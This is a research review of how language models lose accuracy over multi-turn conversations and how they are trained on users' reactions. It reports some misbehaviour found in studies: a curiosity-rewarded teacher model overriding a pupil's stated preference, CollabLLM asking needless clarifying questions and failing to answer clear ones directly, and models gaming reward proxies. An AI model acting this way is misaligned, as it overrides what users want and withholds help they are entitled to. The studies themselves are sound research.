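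The researchers prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each of six writing and programming tasks and ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores averaged 90% when the model received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it received the instruction in pieces. A conversation continued until the model answered correctly or had received every piece, so the models often had several attempts and still did worse.

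The decline was mostly in reliability. Performance in the best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs grew by 112%, according to the summary in *SeDT* (2026). Models tended to write long replies, propose full solutions too early, fill gaps with wrong assumptions and then rely on their own earlier attempts.

Laban and colleagues think the true loss is probably larger, because their simulated user always supplies every fact and rarely goes off topic. But they deliberately made every request incomplete, and many real requests are complete, so the 25-point drop applies to conversations where users leave things out, not to the average conversation.

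A follow-up paper, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), added users who change their minds. The simulated user could give a new detail, revise an old one (New York becomes Brooklyn), or switch to a related task, such as booking a restaurant after finding one. Each kind of change happened twice, over up to seven user messages. What the user wanted by the last message always matched an existing benchmark problem, so the benchmark's answer key could be used to grade the result. The table shows the percentage correct when the original problem was given in one message, followed by the percentage after the changes.

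| Model | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
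| Kimi K2.5 | 97 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The zeros for software repair are misleading because several agents, including GPT 5.1, reached the limit of 100 tool calls per message, so the scores reflect that limit as well as any misunderstanding. The repair scores also come from only 50 problems, so GPT 5.5's drop from 86% to 80% is a difference of three problems. The maths results are more reliable because they come from 200 problems and all nine models lost between 16 and 22 points.

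Switching tasks lowered maths scores the most. GPT 5.5 scored 96% when the user only disclosed two details late and 97% when the user only revised two, but 87.5% after two task switches. Late details did more harm in web research, where they lowered the same model's score from 65% to 46%.

A model can fail because it misidentifies what the user wants, or because it identifies the goal correctly and still responds wrongly. Tack and colleagues tested for both. When they asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current intent in the maths conversations, it was right 98% of the time after two disclosures, 96% after two revisions and 82% after two switches. In a separate test on database queries, they gave GPT 5.5 a correct summary of the user's wishes with every message. Its accuracy after switches rose from 65% to 75%, below the 80% it reached with a single message. Misidentifying the goal explains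 much of the lost accuracy, but old material in the conversation seems to cause errors even when the model is given the correct goal.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) reports a smaller loss for ten models, including OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, on questions that require several linked facts. Scores fell by 17% in relative terms when clues arrived one at a time. When the models could also search a set of documents, scores fell by 11.7% if the search used all the user's messages and by 16.3% if it used only the latest. The results may not carry over to newer models released since these tests.

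Two other studies with different designs also suggest that models do worse as a conversation continues. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from real patients, GPT-5's average grade fell from 75.2 for the first answer to 59.0 for the next. These answers were to different questions, so the follow-up questions may simply have been harder. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through eight rounds of changing requirements. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the 542 programs lost some behaviour that had worked earlier.

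Training can close at least part of this gap. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a self-training method that closed 75% to 100% of it on maths problems split into pieces, although the smallest model became worse at problems stated all at once.

### Giving each reply its share of the credit

When the reward belongs to a whole conversation, a training method has to decide how much each reply contributed. This is the credit assignment problem. CollabLLM solves it by simulating the future. For a reply *a_t* to a history *s_t*, with a user whose goal is *g*, the score is

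$$\mathrm{MR}(a_t \mid s_t, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot|s_t,a_t)}\left[\, R(s_t, a_t, f \mid g) \,\right]$$

where *f* is a possible continuation. A language model that knows the goal plays the user for a few more exchanges, and the program scores the entire conversation and averages over continuations. The score combines success at the task, a penalty for length, and a judge model's rating of qualities such as interactivity. A reply that delays the answer can therefore score well if the delay leads to a better one.

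Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way. In one version, the share of correct programs rose from 9.3% to 13.0% and maths accuracy rose from 11.0% to 16.5%. Without this training, the model reached 11.0% and 12.5% when instructed to ask questions. Interactivity ratings rose much more, but the training reward already included a judge's rating of much the same thing.

The test with people is better evidence. In it, 201 online workers wrote a document with an assistant, in at least eight exchanges. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and the work took 10.4% less time. One participant liked that the assistant made them think of new things, while another complained that it asked for information it already had.

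That complaint is consistent with a separate test on clear and ambiguous questions. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, but it also failed to answer 28% of the clear ones directly, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. A deployed coding agent trained on its users' reactions also began to ask too many questions.

Gao and colleagues compare two futures instead of scoring one. Their method, REFUEL, takes a conversation up to some point, generates two different replies *a* and *a′*, and lets the current system finish both conversations with a simulated user. A reward model scores each complete conversation, giving *R* and *R′*. Everything before the two replies is identical, so on average the difference *R* − *R′* equals the difference in long-term value between them. REFUEL then adjusts the policy to fit

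$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a'|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a'|s)}\right) \approx R - R'$$

When *η* = 1 and the difference is 0.7, the system is trained to double the odds of choosing *a* over *a′*. A larger *η* makes each update bigger. The system generates new conversations for each round of training, so it learns from the kind of history its own replies produce.

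The experiments trained Llama-3-8B, and Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user for up to five exchanges. GPT-4 compared the trained model's replies with those of the original 8B model. The first two rows of the table show the results of training on only the last reply with REBEL, a single-reply method that REFUEL builds on.

| System | Win rate, first reply | Win rate, fifth reply | Average over five |
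|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, recorded conversations | 51.6% | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| REBEL, the system's own conversations | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.4% | 55.4% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from using the system's own conversations. Training replies throughout the conversation, and crediting each for what followed, added 2.4 points to the average win rate, a modest gain given that each win rate is based on 500 prompts. Gao and colleagues emphasise that their small model beat the 70B model in long conversations. It did so on the fourth and fifth replies, but the larger model was still ahead on average.

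Simulating extra futures is expensive. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, avoid it by learning from finished conversations which replies tend to go with success. Their method, ITPO, trains a copy of the language model as a scorer. The scorer learns to make replies from successful conversations more probable than a frozen reference model does, and replies from failed conversations less probable. For reply *k*, the score *S_k* is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, multiplied by a constant. A normalised version of ITPO then divides the final reward *R* among the replies:

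$$R_k = \frac{e^{S_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/\eta}}\, R$$

If a conversation with three replies earns 0.8, the replies' scores are 2, 1 and 0, and *η* = 1, the replies receive rewards of about 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. *η* controls how evenly the method spreads the reward. A very small value gives everything to the top-scoring reply, and a very large one divides the reward equally.

Wang and colleagues compared this with the usual practice of giving every reply the full final reward. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with one standard algorithm, accuracy in maths tutoring rose from 29.1% under the usual practice to 32.5%, overlap with a target document from 37.4 to 44.8, and the score for medical consultations from 65.1 to 69.2. They also asked three experts to pick the best and worst reply in each of 32 conversations. The scorer matched 48 of the 64 choices, while Gemini 3.0 Pro, a much larger model,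 matched 58.

The drawback of this saving is that ITPO's scorer learns from associations, so it can credit a reply for success that came from the user. For example, users who explain themselves well may tend to receive a certain kind of reply and also tend to succeed. The scorer can then credit the reply for the effect of their clear explanations. REFUEL avoids this problem by comparing two replies to the same history, so a consistent difference in outcome must come from the replies.

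### Rewarding a system for finding out

A good final outcome gives a system an indirect reason to learn about its user. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, add a direct one. In their main experiment the system is a teacher, and the hidden part of the state is the pupil's type, for instance one who learns best from stories or one who prefers hands-on activities. A separate language model reads the conversation and gives a probability for each type, which serves as the belief. After each exchange the teacher earns a bonus of

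$$p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*)$$

where *u\** is the pupil's true type. The researchers know the type because they assigned it to the simulated pupil. Nobody could compute this bonus for a real user whose type is unknown.

Subtracting the previous probability means that an exchange earns a bonus only if it improves the belief. If the probability of the true type rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.95, the bonuses are 0.4 and 0.05, which sum to the total gain of 0.45. Wan and colleagues also tried a bonus of *p* − 0.5 after every exchange. The same conversation would then earn 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85, and each extra exchange would add another 0.45 even if the belief stayed at 0.95. Teachers trained with that bonus did prolong their conversations.

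Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as judge, preferred the teacher trained with the subtracted bonus to one trained without any bonus in 75% of comparisons on personalisation, but in only 40% on the general quality of the conversation. A version using the logarithm of the probability did about as well on personalisation, at 74%, and better on quality, at 57.5%.

Another variant rewarded the teacher when the belief became more certain, whether or not it was correct. This led to what Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior". In one conversation, the pupil asked for stories and the teacher insisted on hands-on activities. The researchers attribute this to the teacher trying to make the pupil look like one particular type. Like the voicemail system that could increase its reward by changing what callers wanted, the teacher could earn reward by either discovering a preference or overriding it.

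*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with requests for long research reports, where a misunderstanding can waste half an hour of automated searching. Someone who asks for "a report about deep research agents" may be a product manager interested only in commercial products. IntentRL trains a separate model to ask questions before the research starts, and a summary of the answers goes to the research system. The user's full intent is the hidden state, and each question is an action.

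The researchers created hidden intents by removing specific requirements from a benchmark's detailed requests and adding preferences inferred from its marking criteria. From 50 requests they generated 2,347 dialogue turns. A question scores higher the closer its meaning is to an intent that the system should uncover at that point, and asking one thing at a time gets a bonus. The later stage of training also penalizes repeated or irrelevant questions. Although the researchers describe the task as a POMDP, training scores each question separately. This is possible because each question can be compared with the list of hidden intents before the report is finished.

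When IntentRL asked nine questions per request, 36% of them matched a hidden intent, and together they covered 27% of the hidden intents. The corresponding figures were 21% and 18% for the best competing method, and 11% and 7% for the clarification step built into OpenAI's research product. (The paper swaps the definitions of these two measures at one point, but its analysis of shorter and longer dialogues fits the reading given here.) Going from nine questions to 12 uncovered few additional intents and lowered the quality of the reports.

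IntentRL improved the reports, raising the overall score for OpenAI's research system from 36.6 without clarification to 44.9, compared with 40.3 for the system's own clarification step. But the hidden intents came partly from the criteria used to mark the reports, so a successful question could reveal some of those criteria to the research system. A test with real user profiles avoids most of that problem. In that test, IntentRL raised the system's personalisation score from 5.29 to 6.10, and OpenAI's own step achieved most of the same gain, raising it to 5.99.

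Asking questions helps little if a model misreads the answers. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) examined this in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* using planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or directing a rover. They gave each model some of a person's goals and a plan the person had made under mistaken beliefs about the situation, then asked it to name all the goals. The main comparison used Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3.5-27B and Mistral-Small-24B, with another model playing the person. Most runs with Llama-3.3-70B did not finish.

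None of the models asked a question unprompted, but this is weak evidence about their habits because the prompt told them to name the goals. When Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask first, Gemma's share of completely correct answers on the blocks puzzles rose from 11–13% to 42–47%, depending on the wording of the prompt. Qwen's share on the rover puzzles fell from 43–52% to 32–37%. After asking questions, Qwen more often added goals that the person did not have. The simulated person partly caused the mixed results, since it sometimes gave false information and sometimes simply listed the goals.

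### Why this training is still difficult

A single reward at the end of a conversation gives little information about any one reply. Rewarding intermediate steps gives the model more guidance but also more proxies to exploit. *CollabBench* (2026), which trains models to cooperate with varied partners, argues that a final score cannot capture skills such as empathy and awareness of the partner, and adds a reward at every step. That reward had to combine measures of how often and how well the model communicated, to keep the model from being rewarded for frequent, empty messages.

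Conversations also vary widely by chance, because two users with the same goal may write different things. Suppose one reply leads to success in 50% of conversations and an alternative in 60%. After 100 simulated conversations for each, the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points, so the worse reply will sometimes appear better. A method can average out this noise over many examples, but each example requires generating several replies and simulated messages.

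Researchers rely on simulated users because training needs so many conversations. CollabLLM, REFUEL, ITPO, the curiosity reward and IntentRL all used language models to play the user, and among their main experiments only CollabLLM's included live conversations with people. Whether or not these simulators closely resemble people, they make training easier because the experimenter often supplies the goal and a reference for computing the reward (a target document, a correct answer or a true user type), which real users do not provide.

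## What signals do users leave, and how can a model learn from them?

Much of the public research on how real users react to chatbot replies uses two datasets. WildChat contains over a million conversations with ChatGPT, from people who received free access in return for sharing their logs. The other comes from BlenderBot 3, a social chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022 with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

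The BlenderBot figures in the table come from *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023). The WildChat figures come from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), and the percentages cover conversations with more than one exchange.

| Signal | How common | What it could mean | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
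| Thumb or emoji | BlenderBot: 2.3% of replies liked, 2.2% disliked | Approval or disapproval, or someone testing the button | Within seconds |
| Complaint, correction or added detail | WildChat: 26.5% of user messages | The reply was wrong, or the request left something out | Next message |
| Same request again | WildChat: 4.8% of user messages | The reply failed, or the user wants another version | Next message |
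| Praise | WildChat: 1.3% of user messages | The reply helped, or the model broke a rule for the user | Next message |
| Copying the reply | No figure in either study | The text was useful, or the user wants to show someone a mistake | Seconds or minutes |
| Keeping an edit | No figure in either study | The edit was right, or nobody checked it | Minutes to weeks |
| Long conversation | Average of 2.5 exchanges in WildChat, 23 messages in BlenderBot | Enjoyment, or trouble getting an answer | End of the conversation |
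| Return visit | No figure in either study | Usefulness, habit, or a problem that is still unsolved | Hours to weeks |

Users rate few individual messages, but 31% of BlenderBot's users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Xu and colleagues asked paid workers to judge some of the same replies. The workers rated 90% of the liked replies as good, compared with 82.5% of replies with no thumb, so a thumbs-up adds little information. A thumbs-down adds more, since the workers rated as good only 38% of the replies that users had marked "off topic" and 53% of those marked "nonsensical". The workers had not taken part in the conversations, so some of these disagreements may be their mistakes.

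Estimates of how common written feedback is depend on what counts as feedback. Jin and colleagues' figures imply that 38% of WildChat messages after the opening request contain praise or a renewed attempt with new information. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, counted only messages that clearly judge the previous reply and found 17% negative and 1% positive. Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 30 of the second messages. A message such as "now make it shorter" could be a complaint about length or the next step in the work, and the teams used different rules to tell the two apart. Automatic detection adds error. Liu and colleagues' prompted language model found only 36% of the feedback they had labelled by hand.

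Conversation length means different things in different products. People talk to a social chatbot for fun, so a long chat may mean that they enjoyed it. With an assistant, a long chat may mean that the assistant keeps failing. In 83% of user messages after the fifth turn in WildChat, the user tries again and gives feedback.

Signals that arrive later can reflect more of a reply's consequences, but they are harder to connect to that reply. A thumbs-up applies to one message, whereas a user who returns the next day may have read twenty replies, and the visit doesn't show which of them led to the return.

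### Earlier attempts to learn from deployment

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding" chatbot that collected its own training examples. After each user message, it estimated how satisfied the user was. If the estimate was above 0.5, the message became an example of what to say at that point in a conversation. Otherwise the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said instead, and was later trained to predict the user's answer. About half of the answers in a sample were usable word for word, and most of the rest were suggestions or instructions.

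The researchers combined 60,000 examples of each kind with up to 131,000 from conversations between people. Both kinds improved the chatbot, regardless of how much human conversation data it started with. The chatbot's partners were paid workers making small talk, in which both sides play the same role. Imitating satisfied users makes less sense for an assistant, whose users mostly ask for things.

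BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3, learned from the public. About 30% of participants sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the bot, so Xu and colleagues looked for ways to ignore users who gave bad feedback. They trained a reward model to tell good replies from bad ones. Trained on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, it reached 80.7% accuracy. Removing users whose ratings often contradicted the model's predictions raised that to 82.0%. Training on only 22,928 judgements from paid workers gave 88.8%, and combining the two sources gave 89.2%. Paid workers also labelled the test data, which favours models trained on their judgements.

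Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were more useful for training a reward model than for training the chatbot directly. In experiments with a smaller BlenderBot, training directly on the ratings reduced the overlap between its replies and replies written by experts. Using the ratings to train a reward model, which then graded every logged reply, slightly increased the overlap. The final system learned to produce replies that its reward model rated good and to avoid those it rated bad. Evaluators judged 94.4% of the final system's replies good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

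Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used data from the same deployment but not the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They trained classifiers to predict how a user would react to a reply, such as whether the user would answer at all or write at least 20 words. For each new message, a smaller BlenderBot generated 20 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the best predicted reaction. The table shows how often people preferred these replies to the original model's, minus how often they preferred the original's.

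| Predicted reaction | Lead over original | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 17% | 9% |
| User answers at all | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words, positive tone | +6.5 points | 9.5% | 6% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

Only the leads for the 20-word and joy signals were statistically significant at the 5% level. Selecting for any answer at all gave no improvement and produced the most controversial replies, possibly because people tend to answer when provoked. The 20-word signal is more troubling, because evaluators liked its replies best overall even though more of them were unfriendly. Selecting for joy roughly halved the controversial replies, but Pang and colleagues note that it could also discourage talk about serious matters, such as injustice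 or a bad day.

### WildReward: grading reactions on a scale

A classifier of this kind predicts yes or no, while WildReward, the reward model that Peng and colleagues trained, uses degrees of satisfaction. A language model first assigns each follow-up message in WildChat to one of five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement, or explicit satisfaction. If the evidence is weak, it chooses neutral.

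The researchers then corrected the labels in two ways. First, to find hidden approval, the program relabeled a neutral message as positive if the user gave positive feedback within two turns of it on a similar topic, which added about 12,310 examples. Second, users may complain when a chatbot rightly declines a dangerous request, and a reward model trained on those complaints would learn that refusing is bad. A language model found 572 such complaints, and the researchers corrected their labels.

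They then dropped the remaining neutral messages, which left about 186,000 examples with grades *y* from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction). For each conversation and reply, together called *x*, the reward model estimates three probabilities: that the grade is above 1, above 2, and above 3. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\,\log P(y>k\mid x)+\mathbb{1}(y\le k)\,\log\big(1-P(y>k\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

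where 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if not. For a reply with grade 3, the right answers are yes, yes and no. This is called ordinal regression, because it uses the order of the grades. The score of a new reply is

$$R(x)=1+\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(y>k\mid x)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score, which is the expected grade, is 2.6. The training objective makes no assumption about the distance between grades, but the score gives every step equal weight, so moving from rejection to correction counts as much as moving from engagement to satisfaction.

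The 8-billion-parameter WildReward outperformed eight conventional reward models on the hardest part of one benchmark, which tests whether a model can ignore style and pick the correct answer (69.7%, against 62.8% for the next best). On RewardBench, an older and widely used test, it scored 86.0%, compared with 95.1% for the best conventional model. Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B. Llama wrote eight replies to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring reply more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model scored the replies.

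The 572 corrected refusals made up about 0.3% of the labels, yet they largely determined whether the reward model leaned towards refusing or answering. Without the correction, a smaller WildReward preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer in only 28.5% of test cases, down from 90.4%. But for harmless questions, its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer rose from 72% to 97%.

The level called positive engagement, which treats a relevant follow-up question as mild approval, is also open to doubt, because people ask follow-up questions when a reply has confused them too. Training on that grade could therefore reward a model for leaving things out, although in a sample of 20 relabelled messages, 18 fitted the assumption behind the search for hidden approval.

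### ImplicitRM: what silence means

WildReward needs a written reaction, but a user who copies a reply into a document may write nothing more. Other users may like the reply just as much without copying it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method for learning from actions such as copying.

An uncopied reply may be good or bad, so copying data contain no definite negatives. People also often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy friendly chat, however much they enjoyed it. If a developer treats every uncopied reply as a failure, the reward model will learn to give chat low scores.

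ImplicitRM assumes that a copy occurs only if the user likes the reply and is also inclined to act on that kind of reply. This gives four possible groups: liked with an inclination to act, liked without one, disliked with one, and disliked without one. Only the first group produces a copy. Let *p* be the probability that the user likes the reply and *t* the probability that the user is inclined to act. After seeing no copy, the probability that the user liked the reply anyway is

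$$P(\text{liked}\mid\text{no copy})=\frac{p\,(1-t)}{1-p\,t}$$

Two replies might each have a 70% chance of being liked but differ in *t*, the chance that a user who likes a reply copies it (the values here are invented). For an answer to a factual question, with *t* at 0.8, the chance that the user liked it falls to 0.14/0.44, or about 32%, if they don't copy it. For a chat reply, with *t* at 0.1, it falls only to 0.63/0.93, or about 68%, because users rarely copy such replies even when they like them.

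Training repeats two steps. First, the program uses its current estimates of *p* and *t* to calculate how likely each uncopied reply is to be liked or disliked. Then it adjusts the estimates to fit those probabilities, counting every copied reply as certainly liked. An uncopied reply from the example would count as 32% liked and 68% disliked.

The paper proves that the method is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, but copying data alone cannot establish that they are. Suppose users copy 8% of a certain kind of reply. They might like 80% of these replies and copy 10% of the ones they like, or like 10% and copy 80% of those. Both explanations predict the same logs, and training will not move the program away from whichever one it starts with. Separating liking from the habit of copying requires outside information, such as a small survey.

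Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of replies with known ratings, not on real copying logs. They hid all the negative ratings and some of the positive ones, then checked whether the method could recover the true ratings. The table gives *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating.

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
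|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Treating silence as dislike is clearly a poor choice in this setting, and ImplicitRM is only slightly better than the best competing method. The simulation made the chance of a reaction depend on whether the reply was good, so it doesn't directly test the case that motivates the method, in which the chance depends on whether the reply is a factual answer or chat. It also guarantees that every positive signal reflects real approval, whereas people sometimes copy a reply to show a friend how bad it is.

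### Self-distillation: the same reply in hindsight

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a language model on user feedback without a reward model. A language model can often correct itself after reading a user's complaint, so they train it to respond from the start as it would have if it had seen the complaint. Distillation normally means training one model to imitate another. This method is called self-distillation because the model imitates a better-informed version of itself.

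Each training example consists of the dialogue history *x*, the reply *y* and the user's next message *o*. The model calculates the probability of every token in the reply twice, once from the history alone and once with the user's next message added to the prompt as a hint about the future. It doesn't write a new reply. For token *i*, the training signal is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

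$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where *y*₍<i₎ stands for the part of the reply before that token. If the hint makes a token more likely, *A_i* is positive and training raises the token's probability. If the hint makes it less likely, *A_i* is negative and training lowers it.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a "YES or NO" answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they asked for only YES or NO. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the hint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.5 to 0.05. The signals are then about +0.4 and −2.3. Training reinforces "YES" and discourages the model from continuing after it, whereas a thumbs-down would have applied to the whole reply, including the correct part.

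The signal is also weak when the user's next message is unrelated to the reply. If a user receives a draft email and then asks for 27 times 4, using that question as a hint barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it. This means nobody has to sort the messages into feedback and new requests beforehand.

The main experiments used about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. Older ChatGPT models wrote the replies in these conversations. The table shows benchmark scores before and after training. The last row shows the results of repeating the Qwen3-8B experiment with conversations drawn at random from WildChat.

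| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and code | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
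| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Most changes are small gains. The largest gain is on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two replies is better. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a reply followed instructions such as a word limit, the gains range from 0.2 to 1.3 points. Maths and coding scores fell slightly for the smallest model and after training on random conversations. The small gains are notable because the logged replies were poor examples to learn from. Training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate them lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

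The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe or misleading replies.

Jin and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, turns users' reactions into pairs of better and worse replies. In one version, the model rewrites a criticised reply using the user's follow-up, and training favours the rewrite over the original. In the other, a language model summarises a user's preferences from past conversations, and a reward model uses that summary to pick the best and worst of 64 candidate replies. Ten people compared the results with the original Llama-3.1-8B and preferred the trained models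 73% and 74% of the time. Most of the rewriting version's gain depended on filtering out low-quality examples. In an automatic evaluation based on real users' histories, it gained 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 without. A reward model trained on other data did much of that filtering, so the improvement doesn't come from user feedback alone.

### How noisy is the feedback?

Liu and colleagues doubt that users' comments make good training data. They found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. They therefore focused on complaints and tested whether their content helps produce better replies. For each request that had ended in a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote two new replies, one from the request alone and one from both the request and the complaint. When a reward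 model was given the complaint, it scored the reply based on both higher 48% of the time, about the same as chance. Without the complaint, it did so only 19% of the time.

They then trained two small models on the new replies. The conversations came from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. The table shows the score after training on replies written without the complaint, followed by the score after training on replies written with it.

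| Model and conversations | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results in three of four cases on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but worsened them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows the actual requests less closely.

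In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the feedback is good and the evaluation is flawed. They asked models to revise faulty replies with and without the user's feedback, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro check whether each revision fixed the problem. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, feedback raised the share of fixed problems from 70% to 89% for a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for a small one, Qwen3-8B.

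The researchers then selected the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better overall. It chose the fixed reply in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. In the rest, it preferred the unfixed reply or called a tie. One reason seems to be that models change style more when they revise without feedback, and the judge tends to reward those changes. Another is that a judge may miss errors that a model of similar ability cannot fix without feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash judged replies with known errors, it was right 88% of the time on problems it could fix without feedback and 72% on problems it could fix only with feedback.

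The results from real conversations have a serious weakness, because people agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem. On a sample of 65 verdicts, Cohen's kappa was only 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Both the rise in fixed problems and the selection of cases for the judge depend on the automatic verdicts. If many of them are wrong, some of the judge's supposed mistakes may have been sound choices.

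A test with planted errors is more reliable, with a kappa of 0.81. For this test, a model slightly damaged good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Feedback raised the share of errors repaired from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one. When only the revision with feedback repaired the error, the judge still failed to choose that revision in 45% of cases for the large model and 19% for the small one. But the simulated feedback included exact instructions for fixing the error. For the large model, feedback that indicated only that something was wrong gave about a third of the benefit.

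Judge bias could account for part of what Liu and colleagues found, since they too relied on automatic graders. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because the two teams asked different questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback helps repair the reply it refers to, without training a model, while Liu and colleagues tested whether it improves first replies to other people. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that feedback is useful in that conversation. But a model that learns from it to give everyone vegan recipes has become worse, and even an unbiased judge would score it lower. Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded such personal preferences from their real examples, and their automatic filter kept only 48% of the feedback as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

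Jin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They compared training on rewrites that used the feedback with training on new replies written without it. Using the feedback raised the win rate from 46.3% to 52.0% when the judging took each user's history into account, but only from 34.7% to 35.2% on AlpacaEval, which uses no information about the user.

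## What happened when deployed systems were trained on their users' reactions?

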